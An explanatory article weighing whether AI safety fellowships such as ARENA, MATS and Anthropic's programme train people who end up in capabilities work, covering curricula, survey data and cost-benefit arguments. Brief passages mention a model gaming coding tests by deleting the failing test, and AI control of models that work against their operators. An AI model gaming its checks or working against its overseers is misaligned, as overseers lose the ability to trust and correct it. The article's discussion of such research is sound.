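# Transferability of skills taught in AI safety fellowships to capabilities and product work

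## What AI safety fellowships teach

An AI safety fellowship is a funded programme, lasting from a few weeks to about five months, that trains people for research on reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Most entrants can already program, and many hold a doctorate or are working on one. Charitable funders pay for most programmes, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now run their own. Both are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models.

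The training is mostly hands-on. Fellows further train large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to change their behaviour. They also build tests of what a model can or will do, and write software to examine its internal workings. AI companies pay for the same skills to build stronger models and better products, and people in the field disagree about whether that overlap matters.

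### Bootcamps, mentored fellowships and lab-run fellowships

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a taught bootcamp of four to five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses several safety organisations. Around 30 people take part in each run. They receive no stipend, but ARENA covers their travel, visas, housing and meals, with support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an online interview. For the May and June 2026 run, ARENA received 571 applications, and 27 people started.

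MATS, a nonprofit with sites in Berkeley and London, runs the best-known mentored fellowship. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes ten to twelve weeks of full-time research under one or more mentors, with workshops and talks, and an extension for fellows who show strong potential. The mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and independent groups such as Redwood Research. For the twelve-week cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in autumn 2026, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing, although the programme's application page gives a flat $24,000.

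Getting into MATS takes longer than getting into ARENA. MATS begins with written answers, two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to its Empirical track, one of seven, then take standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors read the remaining applications, often set their own interviews and work tests, and rank the applicants they want. Applicants also rank the mentors, and a matching process determines who gets offers. Another track is Theory, so a fellow can complete MATS without training a model.

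Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, about 2.4 times the weekly MATS stipend, though MATS also provides free housing and meals. Anthropic adds roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Candidates go through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, and the one firm technical requirement is fluent Python. Fellows work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces, on project ideas that Anthropic researchers pitch to them. In one project Anthropic gives as an example, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Undesirable traits spread the same way. The project required fellows to train models and measure them before and after training.

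OpenAI (2026) scheduled its pilot fellowship for 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI asks each fellow to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, in areas including safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and mentors from the company, but no access to its internal systems.

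The programmes share mentors, and three of them also involve Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation handles recruitment for Anthropic's fellowship, offers workspace to OpenAI's fellows, and runs Astra, a mentored fellowship that pays $8,400 a month.

Anthropic's fellowship has also expanded beyond safety. When the company planned its first cohort, for March 2025, it aimed for every fellow to produce a research paper in AI safety. It now recruits fellows for five workstreams: safety, security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from September 2026, lists much the same five for the January 2027 cohort. Anthropic describes some of the projects as "capabilities-focused". Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic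 supports the capabilities fellows directly. Anthropic plans to separate the two sets of applications, but for now they share one portal, and the company considers each candidate for every workstream by default because it expects the skills to overlap.

### ARENA week by week

ARENA publishes its teaching material, which makes it the easiest programme to examine in detail. Its alumni have gone on to MATS and similar fellowships. The curriculum draws mainly on a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, and a bootcamp that Redwood Research ran, and ARENA credits both. On most days participants hear a morning lecture and then work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help.

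**Neural networks.** The first week of ARENA's course is optional. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its adjustable numbers, called weights, hold what it has learned. Participants work in PyTorch, the field's standard programming library. An early version of the course had them write their own convolution functions, which scan an image for local patterns, and load trained weights into a residual network, whose layers add to a running signal instead of replacing it. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* shows that the current material still includes such networks. It also has participants build automatic differentiation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that training can correct it.

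**Transformers and interpretability.** In the second week, participants build a transformer, the type of model behind nearly all large language models. They write their own copy of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, then train it and sample text from it. Next, they use TransformerLens, a library that exposes a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text), to look for induction heads, small components that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. They also work through a study of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Further exercises cover linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations, and steering vectors, which participants add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way.

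In **reinforcement learning**, a program learns by trial and reward. Participants start with small simulated environments and build two kinds of agent. A deep Q-network learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the agent's behaviour directly and limits how much any one update can change it. Participants then implement reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The 2026 material adds LoRA and GRPO. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of extra ones. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

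In the week on evaluations, participants begin with a threat model, an account of what harm a system might do and how. They design a multiple-choice benchmark around it, write a pipeline that uses a language model to draft the questions, and test current models on the benchmark with Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute. They then build agents, which are language models given tools and a loop of instructions so that they can carry out multi-step tasks. The week ends with an introduction to AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators.

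In the last week, each participant completes a capstone project, either replicating a research paper or doing a small project of their own. ARENA suggests, for example, applying the method behind the "Mary and John" study to another of the model's behaviours. The week is also careers week, with talks by people from hiring organisations and conversations with alumni.

The eighth run, in May and June 2026, kept this calendar but changed much of the content. The largest addition was a chapter on "alignment science" by Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, with five sets of exercises that take one to two days each. The chapter covers emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely, and the interpretation of models that reason step by step. *New ARENA material* describes exercises in which participants fine-tune models with LoRA,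 write autoraters (prompts and code that have one model grade another's output), extract "persona vectors" that correspond to a model's character traits, and build a small version of Petri, an automated tool that questions a model to find bad behaviour. Petri came out of Anthropic's fellowship, and three of the five exercise sets draw on Anthropic's alignment blog, so a fair amount of what the London bootcamp now teaches is recent work by a frontier lab's safety team.

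David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, wrote the other notable addition, on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this method, a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running its code or comparing a sum with the correct answer, and the model trains on the results. Participants liked the new chapter and the control material. The additions they requested most often were agentic coding workflows, red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), scalable oversight and more on control. One wondered whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability now that industry priorities are shifting.

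### Who gets in, and how much they learn

ARENA's organisers know that the course could prepare people for other careers. In its report on the seventh run, held in January and February 2026, ARENA says it chooses participants mainly for their technical aptitude, especially in programming, and for their likelihood of going into AI safety rather than general AI development, "despite teaching skills applicable to both". It also advertises narrowly, on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in the safety community's channels and on its mailing list, so that most applicants are already familiar with AI safety.

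ARENA's safeguard is therefore its selection of participants, and it leaves the syllabus unchanged. This approach is sensible if interviews can reveal people's intentions and those intentions last, but it is weaker if they change or safety jobs run out, because ARENA screens people only once, at admission. Anthropic uses slightly different criteria, looking for people who want AI to be safe and beneficial and who would also be interested in a full-time job at Anthropic. In earlier cohorts, it offered full-time jobs to between a quarter and a half of its fellows.

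How much do participants learn? ARENA asked all 29 participants in the seventh run to rate themselves out of ten before the course and again on the last day. The averages rose everywhere:

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Interpretability, overall | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Identifying a circuit in a model | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, overall | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 | 9.0 |
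| Evaluations, overall | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Designing an evaluation | 6.4 | 9.3 |

These gains are large, but they are weak evidence of skill. The course did not end with a test that an outsider could mark, and there was no comparison group of similar people who spent the month studying at home. Participants also rated their enjoyment at 9.7, and people who have just enjoyed a course may rate themselves generously. Beginners are poor judges of how much there is to know, so a "4" from before the course and a "7" from after it may not sit on the same scale. ARENA asked participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right, which doesn't tell us in which direction to correct.

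ARENA's eighth run shows more clearly why self-ratings are hard to interpret. The cohort was ARENA's most academically senior, with twelve of its 26 members holding or pursuing a doctorate, and it came through the most competitive round of applications. Yet its members rated themselves lower at the start than the previous cohort had, for example 3.0 against 4.0 in reinforcement learning. ARENA suggests that people with doctorates from other fields were especially aware of what they lacked, and does not take the lower ratings as a sign of a weaker group. That seems right, but it also implies that a higher rating need not mean more skill.

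ARENA also asked participants how long they would have taken to reach the same level alone, which is more useful to know, though the answers are still their own estimates. In the seventh run, the average was about 9.4 weeks for the whole course, with a little over three weeks for interpretability, three for reinforcement learning, and 1.6 each for the fundamentals and evaluations. In the eighth run, the figure for evaluations fell to 1.3 weeks, so the one-week evaluations course saved little time. One participant in that run thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than the speed. On these estimates, ARENA saves a capable programmer a month or so. This limits how far the course can be credited or blamed for participants' skills, because most of them could have learned the same techniques by themselves if they had got round to it.

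### Safety, capabilities and product work

After a fellowship, people might do safety, capabilities or product work. *Safety work* is research or engineering meant mainly to reduce harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that pursue goals nobody intended. *Capabilities work* is meant mainly to make models able to do more. *Product work* turns a model into something customers use, and keeps it reliable, fast and cheap.

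All of these definitions depend on the purpose of the work, which can be hard for outsiders to see. The categories overlap in Anthropic's reinforcement learning workstream, where possible projects include building training environments to improve Claude's capabilities in the fellow's own field, as well as environments for safety-related tasks. An environment is a collection of tasks together with a program that scores each attempt.

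Suppose a fellow builds a training environment out of broken software. The model has to repair each program, and the scorer rewards real repairs and penalises cheating, such as deleting the test that the program fails. A safety researcher could call this safety work because it trains the model not to game its instructions. It is also capabilities work because it makes the model better at programming, and it is useful for product work because customers who pay for a coding assistant want repairs that hold. The code is the same whichever of these reasons it was commissioned for, and often there will have been several.

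Most AI jobs are fairly easy to classify as safety, capabilities or product work. For example, someone who cuts the cost of serving a chatbot does product work, and someone who tests whether a model would help to make a pathogen does safety work. The hard cases mostly involve training and evaluating models, which is mostly what the fellowships teach. Any count of how many alumni work "in safety" therefore depends in part on who classifies the jobs.

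### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call it *transfer* when people apply what they learned in one situation to another. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth ran the classic experiments, described in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they improved, then asked them to judge larger figures and other shapes. Some of the improvement carried over, but much less than one would expect if practice had improved judgement in general. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that training in one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

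Later researchers distinguished near transfer, between tasks that closely resemble each other, from far transfer, between tasks that do not. They disagreed about how often far transfer happens, partly because they meant different things by "far". *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, 2002) addresses this by splitting distance into separate dimensions. Some concern what a person carries over, which may be a specific procedure or a general principle. Others concern how far the new situation is from the old one in field of knowledge, physical and social setting, time, purpose, and task format.

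In AI work, near transfer means performing the same operations for a new purpose, and far transfer means carrying over only general habits of thought. For example, a participant might write a PPO agent in ARENA's reinforcement learning week and a year later use PPO to make a shopping assistant more persuasive. The purpose is completely different, but the field of knowledge and the procedure are the same, and on Thorndike and Woodworth's account the shared procedure makes the training useful. Part of the job will still be new, because the setting has changed somewhat, from exercises on small models to a company's own systems and data. The same person's practice in threat modelling would probably help much less with the shopping assistant, since only the habit of asking early how something might go wrong would carry over.

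## The case that hands-on training supplies capabilities and product teams

Some people who fear the effects of advanced AI think that safety fellowships make the problem worse, because AI companies can hire the people they train and put them to work on stronger models. The argument doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. It has five steps:

1. Safety fellowships teach skills that capabilities and product teams use.
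2. Safety jobs and grants are fewer, less secure and worse paid than jobs on those teams.
3. Over a few years, a good many of the people trained therefore move into capabilities or product work.
4. Their work speeds up AI development.
5. Faster AI development is bad, because it leaves less time to make the systems safe.

If all five hold, the fellowships do some harm. Whether that harm outweighs the good also depends on the people who stay in safety. Defenders of the fellowships reply that one added safety researcher does far more good than one added capabilities researcher does harm.

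Every step in the list except the last is a factual claim, but some are much easier to check than others. One can compare a syllabus with job adverts, count vacancies and ask alumni where they work. It is harder to estimate how much any of those alumni sped up AI development, because nobody can observe the same years without them. Product work complicates the estimate further, because an engineer who makes a chatbot cheaper to run hasn't made the next model stronger, though the extra revenue may help pay for it.

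Whether faster AI development is bad depends partly on facts, such as how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. It also depends on values, because people disagree about how to weigh that risk against the benefits that slower development would delay, such as new medicines. Someone who thinks AI progress is mostly good could accept the rest of the argument and conclude that the fellowships are useful training for industry.

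The argument also assumes that the fellowships change what people do afterward. If a strong programmer would have joined OpenAI anyway, a month at ARENA adds little to the harm. The assumption is more plausible for someone who would otherwise have stayed in physics or finance but discovers through a fellowship that they are good at training models.

### The 2023 exchange about ARENA

ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, had to answer a short version of this argument in 2023, after the bootcamp's second run. The six-week run, from 22 May to 30 June, included four days on training at scale, which covered graphics processors and how to spread a model's training across many of them. When Kathryn O'Rourke and McDougall published their *ARENA 2.0 Impact Report* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers read, a reader who had skimmed it commented that ARENA seemed to have "successfully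 trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers".

McDougall thought this was a valuable point and that the report should have dealt with it better. His answer was mostly about who the participants were and whom they met. ARENA had selected strongly for people who already knew about alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) and had advertised where it expected to find them. Participants shared an office with MATS fellows and independent researchers, and joined them for talks and discussions. They all chose final projects related to alignment, although ARENA did not strictly require it, and nearly half were still working on those projects. McDougall had also got to know each participant and discussed their plans. He accepted that some might not go on to do safety research, but was fairly confident that ARENA had made this as unlikely as it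 could.

McDougall also cited the exit survey, in which the median participant put the chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety at over 70%. He warned that such answers may not predict what people do. Even if they do, and each of the 16 people who answered ARENA's career questions had a 70% chance of a technical safety career, about five would do something else. Some of the five might well go into AI governance, in which several participants became more interested during the course, but a few could become capabilities engineers.

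A second commenter said that people who finish a course like ARENA's may apply for capabilities jobs they would rather not take, because the field they are entering is unstable, pays less and has fewer openings. The commenter added that what people do in the first year is weak evidence of where they will be after two or three, but thought ARENA was choosing its participants well.

McDougall agreed that ARENA would lack much of the relevant information for a while. He pointed to its first run, about a year earlier, which had only five full-time participants. All five had gone on to do things he was excited about, such as internships at an academic safety centre, interpretability work at the nonprofit EleutherAI, and grant-funded alignment research. He believed that Redwood Research's earlier bootcamp had an even higher success rate. He also disagreed with the idea that people acquire neutral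 skills and then choose a side. He thought much of the benefit came from the friends and motivation that participants gained. He himself had quit his job to work on alignment after Redwood's bootcamp, before he was ready to apply for full-time posts.

He said he would change his position if check-ins a year or more later showed that a "nontrivial fraction" of ARENA or Redwood bootcamp alumni were working in capabilities, but he did not think this at all likely.

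A participant in the second run replied that there was "a good chance I work in capabilities next year". They would mostly have preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but alignment work had very little funding, and they had gone several months with partial funding or none. If that went on, they would need a job somewhere, and they preferred capabilities work to quantitative trading or a job outside machine learning. They didn't blame ARENA. They thought anyone who trains competent technical researchers will give them enough skill to work on capabilities, and that McDougall had taken reasonable steps to steer people towards alignment.

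This is one person's stated plan, and it may have changed. But the case fits the critics' argument closely, because ARENA had apparently succeeded in selecting someone who wanted to do alignment research, and a few months without a steady income were still enough to make them consider the alternative.

Participants in that run finished more than three years ago, so McDougall's prediction is now old enough to test. The test would need a list of the alumni and their present jobs, and an agreed threshold for a "nontrivial fraction", since he gave no number. ARENA's usual measures of success would not be enough. *ARENA 6.0 Impact Report*, which covers the September 2025 run, judges that cohort by whether ARENA found good participants, taught them machine-learning skills for safety work, brought them into the safety community, and sped up their move into safety careers. None of these criteria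 counts people who later leave for capabilities work.

### What recruiters' interest shows

Just after the 2023 course, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted ARENA to ask whether any participants might be a good fit for their companies. ARENA counted this as a success because it suggested that the companies wanted to hire people with the skills the course taught.

ARENA's inference was reasonable. Some of the best-known safety teams are inside these companies, and a course that didn't interest their recruiters would probably be failing to prepare anyone for those teams. A critic could equally argue that recruiters at an AI company fill many kinds of post, and that their interest confirms the skills are worth money to the companies building the strongest models. We would expect the recruiters' approach whether the companies wanted safety researchers, good engineers in general, or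 both, so we can't tell from it which they wanted.

The jobs participants took would be better evidence. When O'Rourke and McDougall wrote, one participant had joined an evaluations team at OpenAI, which sounds like safety work. Another had reached the final rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind, which could involve safety or capabilities work. Two cases are too few to support a conclusion, and ARENA pointed out that many of the others were undergraduates who would not be looking for jobs for another year or two.

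ARENA's plans for following up with its participants had the same ambiguity. It planned to ask them after about six months whether the course had helped them get their current job and whether they used its skills there. An engineer who trained commercial models could answer yes to both. ARENA also said it would consider a high number of hires at "highly competitive labs" a success, without distinguishing safety teams from other teams. These are sensible ways to find out whether a course taught people something useful, but they would also count a move into capabilities work as a good result.

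ARENA was the first to raise a related worry about published teaching material. By the time of the report, more than 2,800 people had visited the website with its exercises and over 300 had joined an online group for studying them. ARENA wanted to write new chapters on attacking models, on evaluations and on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It left these out of the third run's main course, partly because it wanted to work with more experts first, and partly because good material on any of the three might help capabilities research if it became widely available. ARENA has since added and published a week of material on evaluations. Its interviews don't screen people who download the exercises, and nobody asks those people why they want them.

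### Grants that keep people out of labs, and grants that train them

Funders have worried about the same shortage of safety jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund is a charitable fund that supports independent researchers and people retraining for AI safety. In 2023, a potential donor told the fund that they would have given it $300,000 to $400,000 if they had not suspected that AI safety was really a front for advancing capabilities.

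One of the fund's grantmakers, speaking personally, declined to promise that the fund did more good than harm. They wrote that the most obvious way for it to fail was to advance capabilities more than safety. Some of its grantees did go on to work at labs such as Anthropic and DeepMind, which many people on the forum considered bad for the world. The grantmaker thought safety work at a big lab was probably a good idea, though reasonable people could disagree, but was fairly firmly against taking other jobs there. People sometimes defend those jobs as a way to gain experience for later safety work. The grantmaker doubted that the jobs taught much more than an ordinary machine-learning job in Google's advertising business would, and suspected that the plan appealed to people willing to put their own gain first.

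A colleague who assessed many of the fund's AI safety applications thought that a shortage of grants was probably leading more researchers to join Anthropic. This evaluator knew people who were interviewing for capabilities teams there simply because those were the only jobs they could find that were close to safety and offered a little security. The evaluator strongly suspected that many of the applicants the fund could not afford to support would be much less likely to join a lab if they had funding.

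The grantmaker agreed, but only while money was so short. With more money, the fund would again pay promising people to learn new skills. The grantmaker still considered those grants good value, but they were more likely to help capabilities work than a grant to a researcher who could already get a job at Anthropic and had chosen not to.

A research grant lets a trained person stay out of an AI lab, while a training grant adds another applicant for the same posts. If this is right, the critics' argument is strongest against programmes that train more people while the number of safety jobs stays flat. A funder could then answer much of it by paying for jobs as well as courses.

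### An incentive test for programmes

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argued that work to increase the number of people trying to prevent global catastrophes, mostly from AI, is badly underrated. Her team gave away over $150 million for such work in 2025, and MATS and Constellation are among its largest grantees. In a LessWrong discussion of the post in March 2026, one commenter asked how far such work also creates "pipelines into AI capabilities work", and admitted to not knowing the size of the effect. Another wrote that earlier efforts of this kind had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those counted, the whole enterprise had probably done much more harm than good so far.

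Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that anyone who counted the harms so broadly had to count the benefits just as broadly, including a community with a long public record of taking the danger seriously. He still found it plausible that the total was negative, but his main complaint was that some programmes undermine the good that others do. When a reader asked how to tell them apart, he offered a rough test. The harmful programmes mostly send people to "places where the incentives will point towards building more powerful AI systems", or towards more personal power. The good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening with AI, and to be accurate about it. He called this the best short version he had, and expected exceptions in both groups.

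Habryka's test is stricter than the argument about drift. Someone who joins a frontier lab's safety team and stays for ten years has not drifted, but still works for a company that makes its money from stronger models, and so could count against the programme that trained them. Anthropic's fellowship looks worst on this test because the company hires from it directly. MATS is harder to judge because its mentors come from independent groups as well as labs. The test also doesn't depend on what a programme teaches, so a coding bootcamp would pass if its alumni joined independent auditors.

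The test is useful, but it may oversimplify by treating a company as having a single set of incentives. A safety researcher at a lab may have good reasons to report a dangerous result, and their manager may want to hear it. How often that happens is a factual question that Habryka's short version doesn't settle.

In response to the claim about the founding of the labs, Bergal said she thought that without the movement these programmes built, the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and little extra time. She also expected any future speed-up from such programmes to be much smaller than in the past, because so much money and talent now enters AI for other reasons. For most programmes, she thought the gain in people working on catastrophic risks would far outweigh the boost to capabilities.

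Bergal's team funds these programmes, so she has an interest in the answer, but she also has data that most critics lack. In her team's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. That is decent evidence that programmes can change what people do, which both she and the critics assume. It is much weaker evidence about how many people drift into capabilities or product jobs, because the survey went to people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and would have missed many of those who had left.

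## The case that transfer is unavoidable and outweighed

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, accepts that safety research sometimes helps AI companies build stronger models, and that some MATS alumni go on to do capabilities work. He thinks some of this is unavoidable in useful safety research, and that the good far outweighs the harm. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, also expects the good to outweigh the harm. Whether they are right depends on how many people a programme adds to safety and to capabilities, and on how much difference one person makes in each.

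### Why the overlap is hard to remove

Kidd said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that "all safety work is capabilities work". People often compare AI to an aeroplane, with capabilities researchers building the engine and safety researchers working on the steering. Kidd objects that people only board a plane if they expect it to land where they want to go, so better steering attracts passengers, who then want a faster engine.

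Kidd's example was RLHF, which Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and their colleagues developed as safety work. It also turned raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, and so helped to start the ChatGPT boom. Kidd was undecided about whether it advanced capabilities more than necessary. He suspected that someone else would soon have had the idea, and that the safety field was too small at the time to have made much use of an extra year or two. He also thought that later research on AI control and on debate between models needed the stronger models that followed. These are guesses, and Kidd said he would like to see a simulation of what would have happened otherwise.

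Kidd could think of only one way for safety researchers to keep their results away from capabilities teams. A completely trusted team would have to work in secret, under strict confidentiality agreements and with enormous resources, until its system was ready. It would need the resources for experiments because, in his reading of the last ten to twenty years, theory alone has not made AI much safer. A fellowship whose members publish papers and then look for jobs cannot work this way.

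Taken literally, Kidd's slogan is too strong. A test of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen gives engineers little they can use to make the model more capable. The overlap between safety and capabilities work varies by project, so a programme can still prefer projects with less overlap. But if Kidd is even roughly right, a programme that removed every commercially useful skill from its training would also lose much of its value for safety.

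### What fellows would have done otherwise

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) replied to critics who thought safety programmes were growing too fast and supplying AI companies with staff. He mainly argued that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and mentors mostly chose people who were already involved in AI. If such a person later joins a capabilities team, MATS has not added to the number of capabilities researchers.

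Kidd also described barriers MATS had put up against people who mainly wanted a career in AI. It paid much less than an industry internship, asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, and expected them to know the material of an introductory safety course, which Redwood Research's bootcamp had not required. Anthropic's fellowship can hardly be using low pay as a filter, since it pays at a rate of about $200,000 a year.

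Oliver Habryka of LessWrong doubts that the filter still works at MATS either. He claimed in a comment on Kidd's 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, that half of the people finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed. Someone who attended the 4.0 and 8.0 cohorts had met people in 8.0 who weren't particularly concerned about the danger, but thought that most were very concerned.

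Bergal emphasises how much programmes change people's careers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she mainly argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk has nearly doubled what they could do alone. This works only if persuasion is fairly easy, so she collected accounts from people whose work she admires. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to attend MATS in early 2023, decided that nobody was testing models for deception, and founded Apollo Research to do it. He told her that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before choosing a year of safety internships.

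Bergal says she picked these cases herself. Her team's 2023 survey of 329 people is stronger evidence for university groups and careers advice than for fellowships. A quarter of respondents named a university group among their four main influences and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, but only 2% named MATS. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, so the low figure is little evidence about MATS today.

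Kidd's claim and Bergal's fit together best if programmes mostly redirect people who were going to work in AI anyway. Turning a future capabilities researcher into a safety researcher helps both by adding someone to safety work and by removing someone from capabilities work. But Nanda's story shows that some people would otherwise have gone into finance, and such people add to the harm if they end up on a capabilities team.

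### Why a better ratio is not enough

A commenter on Bergal's post defended MATS with invented numbers. If the world had 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered this "much better", and thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of MATS's fellows would go into capabilities.

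The arithmetic is correct, but the test is very easy to pass. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls whenever the ratio among the people a programme adds is lower than the ratio in the existing field. If the field had 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that added 900 and 100 would pass, because the ratio would fall from 10:1 to about 9.9:1. Few funders would want to pay for a programme that sent nine out of ten people into capabilities.

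The ratio is the right measure in a simple model where dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, and safety depends only on how much safety research exists by then. The time until arrival is proportional to 1/C. Safety researchers do an amount of work proportional to S each year, so the total they finish before dangerous AI arrives is proportional to S/C. In the commenter's example, dangerous AI arrives about 5% sooner, but the world has 43% more safety research when it does.

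A better ratio no longer guarantees lower risk if we relax these assumptions. Governments need years to write laws and set up regulators, so time may be valuable for other reasons, and the extra research may not make up for the time lost. The research may also address the wrong problems. On the other hand, if AI progress depends mostly on computing power, 500 more capabilities researchers would bring the date forward by much less than 5%.

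### The break-even condition

We can avoid the ratio altogether by comparing the good and the harm directly. Let g be the good done by one added safety researcher, and h the harm done by one added capabilities researcher. A programme does more good than harm if

s × g > c × h, or equivalently h/g < s/c.

s/c is the programme's break-even ratio. If a programme adds eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, it is net positive as long as a capabilities researcher does less than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

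Kidd thinks the true value of h/g is far below one. In 2023, he estimated that one more median MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers. His reasons were that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research had more easy problems left to solve. Even if each cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, the rest of the cohort would easily outweigh them.

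In a 2026 comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Kidd went much further, saying he now thought that one added safety researcher probably cancelled out about 100 added capabilities researchers, though 1:10 "isn't crazy". He also said that, in MATS's own career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs 8 to 1. At that ratio, MATS clears the break-even condition by a factor of 800 if h/g is 1/100, and by a factor of 80 if it is 1/10.

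Kidd gave no calculation for the new figure, but the simple model above can supply one. An extra safety researcher raises S/C by 1/C and an extra capabilities researcher lowers it by about S/C², so h/g equals S/C. Ten capabilities researchers per safety researcher therefore gives Kidd's 1:10, and 100 per safety researcher gives his 1:100. A reply under the LessWrong post *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the number of people in AI safety at very roughly 2,000. A ratio of 1:100 would then require about 200,000 capabilities researchers, which means counting a great many people outside the frontier labs. A MATS alumnus who joins a frontier lab's capabilities team is probably well above the median of that group, so 1:10 looks easier to defend for them than 1:100.

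The 8:1 figure also needs adjusting, because it counts alumni by where they work, while the condition is about the people a programme adds. Among 90 alumni, that ratio would put 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities. Some would have had the same jobs without MATS, and some of the safety work may help capabilities teams. The numbers below are invented to show how much each adjustment matters.

| Assumption | Added to safety | Added to capabilities | Break-even ratio |
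|---|---|---|---|
| MATS caused every career | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 40 of the safety alumni and 8 of the capabilities alumni would have had the same jobs anyway | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| 60 of the safety alumni would have had the same jobs anyway, but none of the capabilities alumni | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| MATS caused every career, and each safety researcher also does a quarter of a capabilities researcher's harm | 80 | 30 | 2.7 |
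| 60 of the safety alumni would have had the same jobs anyway, and the rest each do a quarter of a capabilities researcher's harm | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |

The figure of 20 is close to Kidd's picture, in which capabilities alumni were already heading for such jobs. The figure of 2 fits a programme that mostly recruits people already committed to safety and draws its few capabilities researchers from other fields. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, treats alumni's accounts of what MATS did for them as subjective views, not controlled estimates.

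The spillover from safety work deserves more attention than it gets. If each safety researcher does a fraction k of a capabilities researcher's harm, the break-even ratio becomes s/(c + k × s). With an 8:1 split, the spillover does more harm than the alumni who left if k is more than 1/8. Even a programme that sent nobody into capabilities could not have a ratio above 1/k, which is 4 if k is 1/4. So if Kidd is right that all safety work is capabilities work, what fellows research may matter more than how many leave.

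Still, every programme in the table passes comfortably if h/g is 1/10. Rejecting the defenders' conclusion on these numbers requires believing that a capabilities researcher does at least about as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Some people hold views that point this way, mainly because they expect g to be small. One commenter on Bergal's post thought that most current alignment research was useless, as most work in any field is, and that the community did good mainly by helping people understand the situation. Another guessed that half of the people who started in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. That would reduce g, but it should also reduce h, because AI systems would outperform beginners on capabilities teams too.

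### A few people with very large effects

Kidd's ratio compares median researchers, but the total good and harm depend on averages, which a few extreme cases can change substantially. Suppose 800 alumni work in safety and 100 in capabilities, and h/g is 1/10. The harm done by the 100 then cancels the good done by ten of the 800. To cancel the good done by the other 790, one more person would have to do as much harm as 7,900 median capabilities researchers. No ordinary engineer could do that much harm, but the founder of a frontier lab might, if nobody else would have founded a similar one.

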